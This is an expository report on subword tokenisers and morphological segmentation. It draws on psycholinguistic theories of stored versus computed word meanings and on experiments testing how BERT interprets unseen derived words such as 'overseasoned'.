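# Subword Tokenisation, Morphological Segmentation and How Language Models Interpret Unseen Complex Words

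## Words, morphemes and the ways of splitting them

Subword tokenisation cuts text into pieces from a fixed list before a language model processes it. These pieces often do not match the parts of a word that carry its meaning. WordPiece, the tokeniser used by Google's language model BERT, splits the English word *overseasoned* into *overseas* and *##oned*, where the hash signs mark a piece that does not begin a word. *Overseas* refers to foreign countries and *##oned* has no meaning, so neither piece conveys the idea of seasoning. A division by meaning gives *over* and *seasoned*. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021) give this example in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, having found the word used as a complaint in Amazon reviews. How much harm such a split does depends partly on whether the model can retrieve the meaning of the whole word or has to work it out from the parts.

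Tokens are the whole words or fragments of words that make up a model's vocabulary. For each token the model learns a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as its starting point for the token's meaning. Older translation systems had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could do little with any other word. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) proposed using word pieces instead, because a competent translator can often translate a new word from its parts. Most of the 100 rare words they examined in their German training text had useful parts: 56 were compounds, 21 were names, 6 were loanwords and 5 had a transparent prefix or suffix.

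A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or grammatical function. *Unkindness* has three: *un-*, *kind* and *-ness*. *Kind* is the stem, and the prefix *un-* and suffix *-ness* attached to it are affixes. A word with more than one morpheme is a complex word, and there are several ways to form one. Derivation adds an affix that changes the meaning or the word class, as when the noun *isotope* becomes the verb *isotopize*. Inflection produces another grammatical form of the same word, such as *walked* from *walk*. Compounding joins stems, as in German *Sonnensystem* ("solar system"), from *Sonne* and *System*.

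The line between inflection and derivation is fuzzy. *Annoying* is a verb form in "you are annoying me" and an adjective in "an annoying noise". Hofmann and colleagues wanted only derived words, so they removed troublesome affixes such as *-ing* from their list, and they acknowledged that inflection and derivation cannot be cleanly separated.

A split can be morphologically valid without isolating every morpheme. *Over* + *seasoned* is valid because its one boundary is also a morpheme boundary, even though *seasoned* contains *season* and *-ed*. *Tribal* + *ize* is valid for the same reason, although *tribal* comes from *tribe*. *Overseas* + *oned* is invalid because its boundary falls inside *season*.

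### Building a vocabulary

Three algorithms produce nearly all the vocabularies in use. Philip Gage published byte pair encoding (BPE) as a compression method in 1994, and Sennrich and colleagues later adapted it to words. The adapted version starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols inside words, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Hugging Face, a company that maintains a widely used library of language models, gives an example in its course page *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*. The example uses a corpus of five words: *hug* (10 occurrences), *pug* (5), *pun* (12), *bun* (4) and *hugs* (5). The first four merges are as follows.

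| Merge | Count of the pair | Words after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| u + g | 20 | h ug, p ug, p u n, b u n, h ug s |
| u + n | 16 | h ug, p ug, p un, b un, h ug s |
| h + ug | 15 | hug, p ug, p un, b un, hug s |
| p + un | 12 | hug, p ug, pun, b un, hug s |

The process stops at a vocabulary size that the developer sets in advance. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. In this corpus *hugs* happens to be split at its morpheme boundary, but the procedure ignores meaning and will merge a pair across such a boundary if the pair is frequent enough. In *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining*, Bostrom and Durrett (2020) built a BPE vocabulary from English Wikipedia that split *furiously* into *fur* + *iously* and *Completely* into *Comple* + *t* + *ely*.

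WordPiece also merges pairs, by a different criterion. In the account that Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* gives, it divides the pair's count by the product of the counts of its two parts:

score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b))

The score is high when two symbols occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. In the corpus above, *u* occurs 36 times and *g* 20 times, always after *u*, so *u* + *g* scores 20 / (36 × 20), or 1/36. Every other pair containing *u* scores the same. The pair *g* + *s* occurs only 5 times, but *s* is rare, so the score is 5 / (20 × 5), or 1/20. WordPiece therefore merges *g* and *s* first, creating a token that crosses the boundary between the stem *hug* and the plural *-s*. For other pairs, the score favours morphology. It tends to keep the affixes *un* and *able* apart, because each occurs in so many words that even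 a frequent *un* + *able* scores low.

Google never released the code that built BERT's vocabulary, and Hugging Face calls its description of the method a best guess. A guide for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, describes two versions of it. The original starts from characters and merges them into longer strings. The version the guide attributes to BERT starts from whole words. It counts every substring, then, starting with the longest, keeps those above a frequency threshold and subtracts each kept string's count from the counts of the shorter strings it begins with. The uncertainty matters little for *overseasoned*, because BERT's vocabulary and the rule for applying it are both public.

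Unigram, which Taku Kudo introduced in 2018, works in the opposite direction from BPE, starting with far more candidate tokens than the final vocabulary will hold and discarding most of them. Each candidate has a probability, its share of all token occurrences, and the probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The algorithm splits every word in the corpus in the most probable way and adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities of these splits. This sum is the loss, which is small when the vocabulary suits the corpus. The algorithm then works out how much the loss would rise without each token, discards the 10 or 20 per cent of tokens whose removal would raise it least, and repeats. It always keeps single characters so that every word can still be split.

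Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* applies the algorithm to the same five words, with a starting loss of 169.8. Removing *pu* leaves the loss unchanged, because *p* + *ug* and *pu* + *g* are equally probable splits of *pug*. Removing *hug* would raise the loss by 23.5, so it is kept. Because Unigram selects tokens by their usefulness across the whole corpus, common affixes have a better chance of remaining separate tokens than under BPE, which tends to merge them with neighbouring characters. Bostrom and Durrett found that Unigram split *tricycles* into *tri* + *cycle* + *s*, while BPE split it into *t* + *ric* + *y* + *cles*.

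BPE is nevertheless the standard. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) attributes this to fast implementations and the example of influential open models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, and notes that Unigram is harder and more resource-intensive to implement. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), most current open models use either BPE over bytes, the 256 basic values in which computers store text, or a tokeniser that falls back on bytes when it has no suitable token. Both can encode any string. Vocabularies have also grown, from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3. A larger vocabulary can include more complex words as single tokens, so fewer words are split, but it does not improve where the remaining words are split.

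### Applying the vocabulary to a word

A vocabulary alone does not determine how a word is split, because the same letters usually allow several splits. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song et al., 2020) defines the greedy longest-match-first rule that WordPiece uses to choose one. The tokeniser takes the longest token that matches the beginning of the word, removes it, and repeats the process on the remainder.

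1. Look up the whole word. It is not in BERT's vocabulary.
2. Drop the last letter and look again. *Overseasone*, *overseason* and *overseaso* all fail.
3. Look up *overseas*. It is in the vocabulary and becomes the first token.
4. Four letters remain, and they stand inside a word, so look up *##oned*. It is in the vocabulary, and the word is finished.

The search never reaches *over*, although BERT's vocabulary contains both *over* and *seasoned*. It also doesn't revisit a cut when the remainder is meaningless. If at any point no token matches, WordPiece discards the pieces it has found and replaces the whole word with a single token for unknown words.

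BPE normally replays its merges in the order in which it learned them. Sennrich and colleagues give a small example in which BPE learns merges from *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider* that build *low* and a word-final *er*. It therefore splits *lower*, which was not in the training data, into those two parts. Replaying merges in order can also produce splits that ignore morpheme boundaries. *Greed is All You Need* (Uzan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) shows a BPE vocabulary that contains *Ultra* and *modern* but produces *Ul* + *tr* + *am* + *od* + *ern*, because the very common merge of *a* and *m* comes early and joins the two letters across the boundary. With the same vocabulary, the longest-match rule gives *Ultra* + *modern*.

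Uzan and colleagues measured the difference on several collections of English words with known morpheme boundaries. They scored agreement from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and extra boundaries. A BPE vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens scored 0.63 with its usual merges and 0.86 with longest match. So a good part of BPE's poor reputation on morphology comes from how it applies its vocabulary. Longest match still split *overseasoned* wrongly, because the longest first piece was the wrong one.

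The hash signs in *##oned* are BERT's mark for a piece that continues a word. Tokenisers record where words begin in the tokens themselves, so that the text can be put back together. GPT-2 marks the pieces that follow a space with the character Ġ, and the SentencePiece library, which offers both BPE and Unigram, does the same with a low line. Sennrich and colleagues marked the ends of words. Under any of these conventions, a string with the mark and the same string without it are different tokens with separate vectors, and the vocabulary may well contain only one of them.

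This problem is worst for prefixed words. A suffix leaves the stem at the start of the word, where BERT can use the stem's ordinary token if the spelling has not changed. A prefix moves the stem inside the word, where BERT can use only tokens marked with *##*, and most stems have no such token. *Annoying* is in the vocabulary but *##annoying* is not, so *superannoying* becomes *super*, *##ann*, *##oy*, *##ing*. Similarly, *antimicrosoft* becomes *anti*, *##mic*, *##ros*, *##oft*. In these words WordPiece finds the prefix correctly but breaks up the stem. In others, such as *overseasoned*, it joins the prefix to the first letters of the stem. *Inkinetic* starts with *ink*, and *promosque* ("in favour of the mosque") starts with *promo*.

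Hofmann and colleagues found that WordPiece failed to keep the stem in one piece in 90 per cent of words for the average prefix and in about half for the average suffix. They worked around this by inserting a hyphen, so that BERT received *over*, *-*, *seasoned*. BERT's software separates punctuation before it looks for tokens, so it treats a stem after a hyphen as the beginning of a word.

### Splitting at morpheme boundaries

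Morphological segmentation aims to split words at morpheme boundaries. The simplest method strips affixes with the help of a lexicon. Hofmann and colleagues used a program of this kind, which checks whether removing some combination of listed prefixes and suffixes leaves a listed stem. They took all three lists from BERT's vocabulary, so their splits needed no new tokens. The method can't segment a word whose stem is missing from the list, and it can fnd affixes where there are none. For example, it could split *corner* into *corn* and *-er*, although the word isn't formed from them.

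In a finite-state grammar, linguists use a network of states and transitions to specify which morphemes may follow which, and which spelling changes occur where they meet. A program can use the network to analyse a word into morphemes or to generate a word from them. *Morphology Aware Reversible Semantic Tokenization and Hierarchical Word Composition* (2026) describes an example for Tamil, whose twelve networks cover word classes, inflection and compounds, and keep alternative analyses for ambiguous words. Building such networks takes expert labour for each language. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) add in their survey of the field, *Between words and characters*, that many practitioners regard these tools as slow and needlessly complicated, although writing the rules can take fewer resources than training a system to learn them.

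Morfessor, a family of programs that began with work by Mathias Creutz and Krista Lagus in 2002, needs neither rules nor lists. The basic version looks for the lexicon that minimises the total number of bits needed to spell out the lexicon and to write the corpus with it. *Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026) illustrates this with a small corpus in which the words *walk*, *walking*, *walked*, *play*, *playing* and *played* occur 24 times in total. A lexicon of the six whole words has 40 characters, counting an end mark for each entry, and takes about 215 bits at 5.377 bits per character. Writing the corpus with it takes another 59.5 bits, for a total of 274.6. A lexicon of *walk*, *play*, *ing* and *ed* has only 17 characters and takes about 91 bits. The corpus then takes slightly more, 68.8 bits, because words such as *walking* need two symbols, but the total falls to 160.2.

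Morfessor chooses pieces by how compactly they account for a corpus, which favours parts that recur in many words. These parts are often morphemes, but Mielke and colleagues report that the basic version tends to split too much, producing divisions such as *s* + *plit*. Later versions add the categories of prefix, stem and suffix to limit this. A grammar still places boundaries better than Morfessor, at least for Nepali, where *Preserving Morphemes* (2026) compared the two. Unigram selects pieces by a similar criterion to Morfessor's, which helps to explain why its tokens look more like morphemes than BPE's do.

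All three subword tokenisers, and Morfessor in its basic form, produce surface splits, in which the pieces joined in order spell the original word. English stems can change spelling before a suffix. Removing *-ize* from *isotopize* leaves *isotop*, which is neither a word nor a token in BERT's vocabulary, so WordPiece gives *iso*, *##top*, *##ize*. The affix-stripping program of Hofmann and colleagues restores the missing letter to give *isotope* + *ize*, and likewise turns *applausive* into *applause* + *ive*. Grammars can go further and analyse *hoping* as *hope* plus a label for the present participle, or *ate* as *eat* plus a label for the past tense, which surface splitting cannot do.

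Restored stems make text generation harder, because *isotope* + *ize* has to be turned back into *isotopize*, but this is not a problem for a model that only classifies words. When an experiment compares WordPiece with a split that restores stems, both the position of the boundary and the spelling of the stem change, so a gain for the second split could come from either.

### What counts as an unseen word

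A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text. The vocabulary is fixed before pretraining, so later changes to the input normally have to use tokens the model already has. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on labelled examples of a particular task. A word can be new at any of these stages, and researchers use "unseen" and "out-of-vocabulary" in every case.

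BERT's vocabulary does not include *finalize*, so WordPiece splits it into *final* and *##ize*. But Hofmann and colleagues counted 2,540 occurrences of the word in the English Wikipedia, the largest part of BERT's pretraining text, so the model had ample opportunity to learn its meaning. *Tribalize* is in neither the vocabulary nor Wikipedia. There is a small chance that it appeared in the books BERT also trained on, but it is a plausible candidate for a word that the model has to interpret from its parts. In this report, "unseen" without qualification means absent from the pretraining text, because only such words test that ability.

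In the remaining sense, a word is unseen if it is absent from the task's training data. Hofmann and colleagues split the words in their datasets at random into training (60 per cent), development (20 per cent) and test (20 per cent) sets. Every test word was therefore new to the classifier, though many were common words that had appeared hundreds of times in BERT's pretraining data. The translation systems of Sennrich and colleagues had no separate pretraining, so a word absent from the training set was new to the whole system. They called such words "out-of-vocabulary" and counted 1,168 among the 44,085 words of one English–German test. They distinguished these from "rare" words, which appeared in the training set but were not among the 50,000 most frequent.

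Hofmann and colleagues devised a probing task, a simple prediction task that shows what information a model's internal representations carry. A small classifier receives BERT's output vectors for a word such as *overseasoned*, averaged over its tokens, and predicts whether the word is positive or negative. If it succeeds on words outside its training data, the vectors must carry some information about sentiment. Many probing studies train only the classifier, but Hofmann and colleagues fine-tuned BERT as well, so their scores also reflect what BERT learned about stems and affixes from the task's training words.

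## The theory that word meanings are either stored or computed

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how people understand a complex word such as *unkindness*. A reader could recall its meaning as a whole (the storage route) or work it out from *un-*, *kind* and *-ness* (the computation route). Hofmann and colleagues used this distinction to predict that splitting a word badly will harm a language model most when the model has to compute the word's meaning.

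### How people read complex words

Single-route theories allow only storage or only computation. Brian Butterworth's 1983 storage theory gives every complex word its own entry in memory. *Morphological processing in word recognition* (Domínguez, Cuetos and Segui, 2000) likens this retrieval to using a dictionary. It is quick, but it doesn't work for words that have no entry. In a pure computation theory, memory holds stems and affixes, and the reader breaks every complex word into these parts. This works for new words too, but it adds steps to reading familiar ones.

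Much of the evidence comes from lexical decision, a task in which people press a button to show whether a string of letters is a word. Taft and Forster (1975), in *Lexical storage and retrieval of prefixed words*, found that people took longer to reject *juvenate*, the stem of *rejuvenate*, than *pertoire*, which is left when *re* is taken off *repertoire* but is not a stem. They were also slower to reject *dejuvenate* than *depertoire*. Taft and Forster concluded that memory has entries for stems, and that readers break a prefixed word into morphemes before they look it up.

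If readers remove prefixes before looking up a word, *regatta* should slow them down, because they would remove *re*, find no stem *gatta*, and have to start again with the whole word. Domínguez and colleagues describe a 1984 test of this by Henderson, Wallis and Knight. People recognised words like *recover*, which have a real prefix, faster than words like *regatta*. But they were no slower to recognise words like *regatta* than words like *humane*, which don't appear to have a prefix, so the failed search apparently took no extra time.

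In *The processing of affixed words*, Manelis and Tharp (1977) compared three accounts of how readers recognise words. If readers decompose words first and search for the whole word only when that fails, they should accept affixed words such as *darker* faster than unaffixed words with the same ending, such as *sister*. If they search for the whole word first and affixed words have no entry of their own, they should accept affixed words more slowly. If every word has its own entry, there should be no difference. Twenty-four students took 1,342 milliseconds to accept a pair of affixed words and 1,363 milliseconds to accept a pair of unaffixed ones, but the difference was not significant.

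In a second experiment, participants saw a target such as *snow* and had to find it inside *snowed* or the nonword *snowen*. Although they could ignore the ending, they took longer with the nonwords (932 milliseconds) than with the real words (873). Manelis and Tharp took both results as support for storage. However, in testing the "whole word first" order, they assumed that affixed words are never stored. If readers store familiar affixed words and decompose only the rest, that order also predicts no difference for a word as common as *darker*.

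Dual-route theories combine storage and computation. In the parallel version, which Robert Schreuder and Harald Baayen proposed in 1995, retrieving a stored meaning and computing one start at the same time. *Singulars and Plurals in Dutch* (Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder, 1997) modelled the two routes as a race and found that readers store frequent plurals ending in *-en*, even though these are regular. In the serial version, computation begins only after retrieval has failed.

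Hofmann and colleagues cite the 1988 model of Alfonso Caramazza, Alessandro Laudanna and Cristina Romani as an example of the serial version, but this label is disputable. *Morpho-lexical Representations in Naming* (Laudanna, Cermele and Caramazza, 1997) describes the same model as activating whole words and morphemes in parallel. The whole-word route is faster because the other route has to find the morphemes first. Known words are therefore usually retrieved whole, although a rare word with a common stem may not be. New words can only be interpreted through their parts, so the two versions treat them the same way.

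The evidence for this model comes from nonwords. Caramazza, Laudanna and Romani (1988), in *Lexical access and inflectional morphology*, found that the hardest nonwords to reject were those made entirely of real morphemes. One Italian example is *dormevo*, which joins the stem of *dormire* ("to sleep") to a past-tense ending from another class of verbs. Such nonwords might be harder to reject because they look more like real words, an objection that Domínguez and colleagues raise against the *dejuvenate* result. Laudanna and colleagues therefore matched *dormevo* and similar items with nonwords such as *decrelo*, which contain no morphemes but have the same average length and number of similar-looking words. Participants read the items with real morphemes aloud faster, at 582 milliseconds against 607. Recognising familiar parts would explain both effects, since it makes a nonword easier to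 pronounce and harder to reject.

Researchers have not agreed on whether word meanings are stored or computed. In *Morphological Processing as We Know It*, Amenta and Crepaldi (2012) reviewed forty years of research and found no comprehensive theory with substantial support. However, the editorial *Morphologically Complex Words in the Mind/Brain* (2016) reports evidence that adults use both storage and computation.

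Another view is that people handle new forms by analogy with words they remember. Dutch compounds often have a linking element between their stems, as in *schaap-s-kooi* ("sheep stable") and *schaap-e-vlees* ("mutton"). Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, report that speakers have strong intuitions about which element a new compound should take, and prefer the one most common in existing compounds with the same first stem. Speakers can do this by drawing on similar words in memory, without a general rule. Experiments with invented words have produced evidence of analogy in the language model GPT-J.

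### The argument for two routes in a language model

Hofmann and colleagues argue that the structure of a pretrained model makes it a serial dual-route system. Their argument has four steps.

1. A complex word with its own token has its own vector, which can hold any meaning, including a lexicalised one that does not follow from the parts.
2. A word without its own token can still have a stored meaning. If its tokens often occur together in the pretraining text, the model can record what the combination means in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
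3. A word that has no token of its own and never occurred in the pretraining text has no stored meaning.
4. The model must therefore compute the meaning of such a word from its tokens.

They illustrate this with six verbs in *-ize*.

| Word | BERT's tokens | Occurrences in English Wikipedia | Source of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *stabilize*, *realize* | one token each | not needed for the argument | vector for the whole word |
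| *finalize* | *final*, *##ize* | 2,540 | weights |
| *mobilize* | *mob*, *##ili*, *##ze* | 6,904 | weights |
| *tribalize* | *tribal*, *##ize* | 0 | computation |
| *templatize* | *te*, *##mp*, *##lat*, *##ize* | 0 | computation |

"Serial" has a looser sense here than in psychology. The argument sorts words by whether a stored meaning could exist. BERT passes every word through the same layers, and the argument doesn't identify a point at which the model fails to retrieve a meaning and switches to computing one.

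To derive a prediction about tokenisers from this theory, Hofmann and colleagues also assume that a model computes meanings better from meaningful tokens. This assumption does not follow from the model's structure, and they present it as a hypothesis. If it is right, the way a word is split should matter most when the word is rare or absent in pretraining. For example, BERT should understand *templatize* from *te*, *##mp*, *##lat*, *##ize* less well than *tribalize* from *tribal*, *##ize*. The split should matter much less for frequent words. *Mob* is a misleading start to *mobilize*, but the model can learn what the sequence *mob*, *##ili*, *##ze* means from thousands of examples.

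The hypothesis requires splits to be morphologically valid, but a unit can contain more than one morpheme, so *tribal* can serve as one meaningful unit in *tribalize*. Hofmann and colleagues cite linguistic evidence that frequent groups of morphemes can behave as wholes.

The theory also implies that changing a trained model's input can do harm. If the model has stored the meaning of *mobilize* under the sequence *mob*, *##ili*, *##ze*, a better split could prevent it from retrieving that meaning. Hofmann and colleagues tested the theory's predictions by giving BERT derived words with their stems and affixes separated.

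### Computing a meaning from vectors

A system that computes a word's meaning from its parts needs a function that takes a stem and an affix and returns the meaning of the derived word. Researchers worked on such functions before BERT, using vectors that record the contexts a word occurs in. Words with similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions, so researchers use the angle between two vectors to measure how similar the words are in meaning.

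The simplest function is addition. Padó et al. (2016), in *Predictability of Distributional Semantics in Derivational Word Formation*, illustrate it with the German word for "driver":

*Fahrer* = *fahr* ("drive") + *-er*

An affix never occurs alone, so it has no contexts of its own from which to build a vector. One solution is to subtract each stem's vector from that of its derived word and average the differences. But adding this average changes every stem's vector in the same way, and affixes do not always change meaning so uniformly.

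Marelli and Baroni, in *Affixation in Semantic Space* (2015), represent an affix as a matrix instead, a square table of weights that transforms one vector into another:

derived word = stem × affix matrix

Each number in the new vector is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the stem's vector, so the effect of the affix depends on the stem. They explain this with a simplified account of the prefix *re-*. To *re-sing* is to sing again, whereas to *re-open* a door is to put it back in an earlier state. Suppose that verbs for ongoing activities often occur near *continuously*, and verbs for completed changes near *completely*. A matrix for *re-* can then leave most of the vector alone and apply two rules:

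new *back* = old *back* + 2 × *completely*

new *again* = old *again* + 2 × *continuously*

| | *completely* | *continuously* | *back* | *again* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sing* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *re-sing* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| *open* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *re-open* | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The same matrix raises *again* when applied to *sing* and *back* when applied to *open*. An added vector would raise *again* by the same amount for both verbs, and likewise *back*.

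Marelli and Baroni built 350-dimensional word vectors from about 2.8 billion words of text. They trained a 350 × 350 matrix of weights for each of 34 affixes, using at least 50 pairs per affix, such as *think* and *rethink*. Training adjusted the weights to bring the transformed stem vector as close as possible to the actual vector of the derived word. The matrix could then be applied to any stem, including one that had never occurred with the affix.

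They tried this on 600 nonce words absent from the corpus. For each word, ten people recruited online rated how easily they could give it a meaning. *Acneless* and *harassable* scored well, while *hikeless* and *windowist* scored badly. Properties of the computed vectors predicted the ratings, including how close each vector was to those of existing words. A sensible new meaning should have neighbours, such as *pimple* or *lotion* for *acneless*.

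Ordinary reading seems to provide enough material to learn affixes in this way. Korochkina (2026) applied a similar model to the vocabulary of 1,200 popular books and found that it could extract the core meanings of English prefixes and suffixes, even though the books contained many misleading examples.

Shen and Baayen model analogy mathematically. They predict a compound's meaning by adding the vectors of its two parts and an average shift for each part, calculated from the part's family, the compounds that share it. They compared this with a model that learns a single set of weights for all compounds, an approach they relate to Marelli and Baroni's treatment of derivation. Across 44,731 Mandarin compounds, analogy was more accurate on both training compounds and new ones, except three-character compounds, whose families are small and often very unequal in size. The result concerns compounds,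 and affixes usually have much larger families, but it shows that a meaning can be computed without one general rule.

These functions show that computing a word's meaning would require a usable representation of the stem and an affix with a learnable effect, though they don't describe what happens inside BERT. BERT has a token for each when a word is split into *tribal* and *##ize*, but when a stem is split into *te*, *##mp* and *##lat*, BERT would have to reconstruct it first.

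### Meanings that the parts do not settle

Lexicalised meanings are the clearest limit on computing a word's meaning from its parts. In the corpus, the nearest neighbours of *nervous* include *anxious* and *panicky*. When Marelli and Baroni multiplied the vector of *nerve* by the matrix for *-ous*, the neighbours included *bronchial*, *nasal* and *intestinal*. These fit the meaning "relating to nerves", but people don't usually use *nervous* that way. *Grocer* is harder still, because it has the *-er* of someone who does a job but there is no verb *to groce*. Splitting such words correctly doesn't help a model unless it has also stored the meaning of the whole word.

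Some words that look irregular are less of a problem. *Fruitless* has little to do with edible fruit, but the vector of *fruit* already reflects phrases such as "the fruits of their labour", so the function can use that sense to compute the word's meaning.

Multiplying a stem's vector by an affix matrix handles ambiguous affixes better than adding an affix vector does. The suffix *-er* can name a person, as in *carver*, or a tool, as in *broiler*. The matrix for *-er* placed *carver* near *potter* and *engraver*, and *broiler* near *oven* and *stove*, because the stems differ in ways that indicate which reading is likely. The stem does not provide this information when it allows both readings. *Achievement*, for example, can mean the act of achieving or the thing achieved. A function of stem and affix returns a single vector for the word, so the intended reading can only be determined from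 the sentence.

The prefix *un-* raises a different difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues observe that it makes *amusing* negative but *biased* positive. Suppose that a single number represents sentiment, with *amusing* at +1 and *biased* at −1. Adding −2 correctly takes *amusing* to −1, but it takes *biased* to −3. Multiplying by −1 gives the right answer for both. So a function can handle *un-* if it reverses the sentiment of the stem instead of just adding a negative element. The model then has to identify both the prefix and the stem correctly. A word's topic is easier to predict, because the stem alone often indicates it.

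### Doubts about the premises

The division between stored and computed words may not be sharp, and Hofmann and colleagues expect a continuum. A word that appeared five times in pretraining may have left some trace in the model without leaving a reliable meaning. The model could then combine this weak trace with the meanings of the word's parts. If so, the benefit of a good split should shrink gradually as words become more frequent, rather than disappear at a threshold.

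Occurrence counts also don't show which route a model uses. *Finalize* is frequent enough for a model to store its meaning, but that meaning also follows from *final* and *-ize*, so a correct interpretation could come from either source. A correct interpretation of *mobilize* is better evidence of storage, because neither *mob* nor *##ili* suggests the right meaning.

Some of the words missing from Wikipedia may have appeared in the books BERT was also pretrained on. If the theory is right, this would make how a word is split look less important than it is, because stored words should depend on the split less. A word that is new to the model may also have familiar relatives. A model trained on text containing *tribalism* could interpret *tribalize* by analogy, and the result might look just like computation from *tribal* and *-ize*.

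Models that learn to map written forms directly to meanings pose a more serious challenge to the assumption that meaningful tokens work better. Baayen et al. (2011) built a learning network with no representations of whole complex words, and it still reproduced the word frequency effects that psychologists had observed in readers. So if BERT does better on frequent words, it could have a single mapping that was trained more on some inputs than others, rather than two routes. *Reading morphologically complex words*, by Marelli, Traficante and Burani, likewise suggests that such models could give a unified account of findings that are hard to explain with theories that treat morphemes as units.

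Models that use arbitrary pieces of words can fail on unseen complex words. Shen and Baayen describe a model of this type that predicts the meanings of English compounds from short letter sequences. The most informative sequences straddle the boundary between a compound's parts, such as *gw* in *hogwash*. The model works well for compounds it has learned, but it cannot predict the meaning of a new compound if the boundary sequence was absent from its training data.

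Whether BERT has the same trouble with *templatize* depends on how other words based on *template* are split in its training data. If they also begin with *te*, *##mp*, *##lat*, the model could learn what that sequence means and apply it to a new word, even though the sequence's internal boundaries are invalid. The model has much less to learn from if the stem is split differently from one word to the next. The damage would therefore come mainly from inconsistent splits, and an invalid split that recurred reliably could work almost as well as a valid one.

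## Changing how a trained model's input is split

The least compute-intensive way to test whether bad splits harm a language model is to give a trained model the same words split differently. The pretrained weights and the vocabulary stay the same, so better pretraining text or a larger vocabulary can't explain a difference in results.

The comparison slightly favours the old split, because a new one may stop BERT from using meanings it has stored under WordPiece's tokens. A gain from re-splitting is therefore stronger evidence than a loss. Many of the experiments also fine-tune the model on a task, once with each split. Fine-tuning lets the model adapt to the new pieces, but it also lets a model with the ordinary tokeniser learn to compensate for bad splits. Only results with frozen weights show how a split affects a model's use of the knowledge it already has.

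### Telling possible words from impossible ones

In *DagoBERT*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2020) tested BERT with both frozen and fine-tuned weights. Their main aim was to make it generate derived words. For example, given the sentence "this jacket is ___" and the stem *wear*, it should choose the affixes of *unwearable*. They collected 413,271 derived words from Reddit and used only those that occurred fewer than 128 times, because BERT might have memorised the more frequent ones.

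In one test, Hofmann and colleagues gave BERT prefixed words split either by WordPiece or into prefix, hyphen and stem. A classifier had to decide whether each word was possible in a given sentence. Half of the items were real examples from Reddit. The other half kept the sentence and the stem but replaced the prefix with a random one. No stem occurred in both the training and the test data. The table gives the accuracy for the rarest words, the most frequent words and the average of all seven frequency groups. Guessing would score 0.5.

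| Weights and split | Words found once | Words found 64 to 127 times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, split after the prefix | 0.634 | 0.698 | 0.669 |
| Frozen, WordPiece | 0.572 | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Fine-tuned, split after the prefix | 0.762 | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Fine-tuned, WordPiece | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.758 |

With frozen weights, the better split improves performance by almost 8 percentage points. So BERT learned something in pretraining about which prefixes go with which stems, and WordPiece's splits make part of this knowledge hard to use. Fine-tuning cuts the gap to 3.5 points, which suggests that BERT can learn to compensate partly for bad splits.

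Some of the gap may reflect knowledge of prefixes alone. If the random prefixes were sampled uniformly from the list, very productive ones such as *non-* would be more common in the real words than in the false ones. A classifier could then do better than chance using only the prefix.

The gap also grows with word frequency, from 6 points to 9 with frozen weights. It should shrink if BERT stores the meanings of frequent words, but all of these words are rare. Even the most frequent group averages only 3.5 occurrences per billion words on Reddit. At that rate, each word in the group would appear about a dozen times on average in BERT's 3.3 billion words of pretraining text, which may be too few for storage to make a difference.

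The hyphen makes up for missing word-internal tokens, which exist for only 795 of the 20,259 stems in BERT's vocabulary. *Allowed* has no word-internal token, so WordPiece splits *unallowed* into *una*, *##llo*, *##wed*. Hofmann and colleagues tested four ways to handle this problem and measured how well pretrained BERT could then predict a missing prefix. A prediction scores 1 if BERT ranks the right prefix first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on.

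| Method | Form of *unallowed* | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hyphen before the stem | *un*, *-*, *allowed* | 0.272 |
| Stem as a separate word | *un*, *allowed* | 0.226 |
| Stem in word-internal pieces | *un*, *##all*, *##owed* | 0.199 |
| Estimated vector for the missing token | *un*, estimated *##allowed* | 0.171 |

The first two methods put the boundary in the same place and use the same token for the stem, so the hyphen alone adds 0.046. Without the hyphen, nothing in the input shows that *un* and *allowed* form one word. When an experiment compares WordPiece with a hyphenated split, some of the gain may come from the hyphen.

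### Predicting sentiment and topic

The test of possible words doesn't show whether BERT understands them. In 2021, Hofmann and colleagues studied how BERT interprets words like *overseasoned*. They compared BERT using WordPiece with a version they called DelBERT, which receives derived words split into stems and affixes. Both models had to sort single words, without a surrounding sentence, into two classes.

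| Word set | Number of words | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (product reviews) | 239,727 | negative: *overpriced*, *crappy* | positive: *megafavorite*, *applausive* |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 97,410 | physics: *semithermal*, *ozoneless* | computer science: *autoencoded*, *rankable* |
| Reddit (online discussions) | 85,362 | entertainment: *supervampires*, *spoilerful* | discussion: *antirussian*, *immigrationism* |

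Hofmann and colleagues labelled these words automatically. For each word in the Amazon set, they calculated what share of the reviews containing it had four or five stars rather than one or two. They ranked the words by this share, used the top third as positive and the bottom third as negative, and left out the middle. They did the same for ArXiv using the subject of the papers, and for Reddit using two groups of ten forums each, one for entertainment (including *anime* and *movies*) and one for discussion (including *politics* and *science*).

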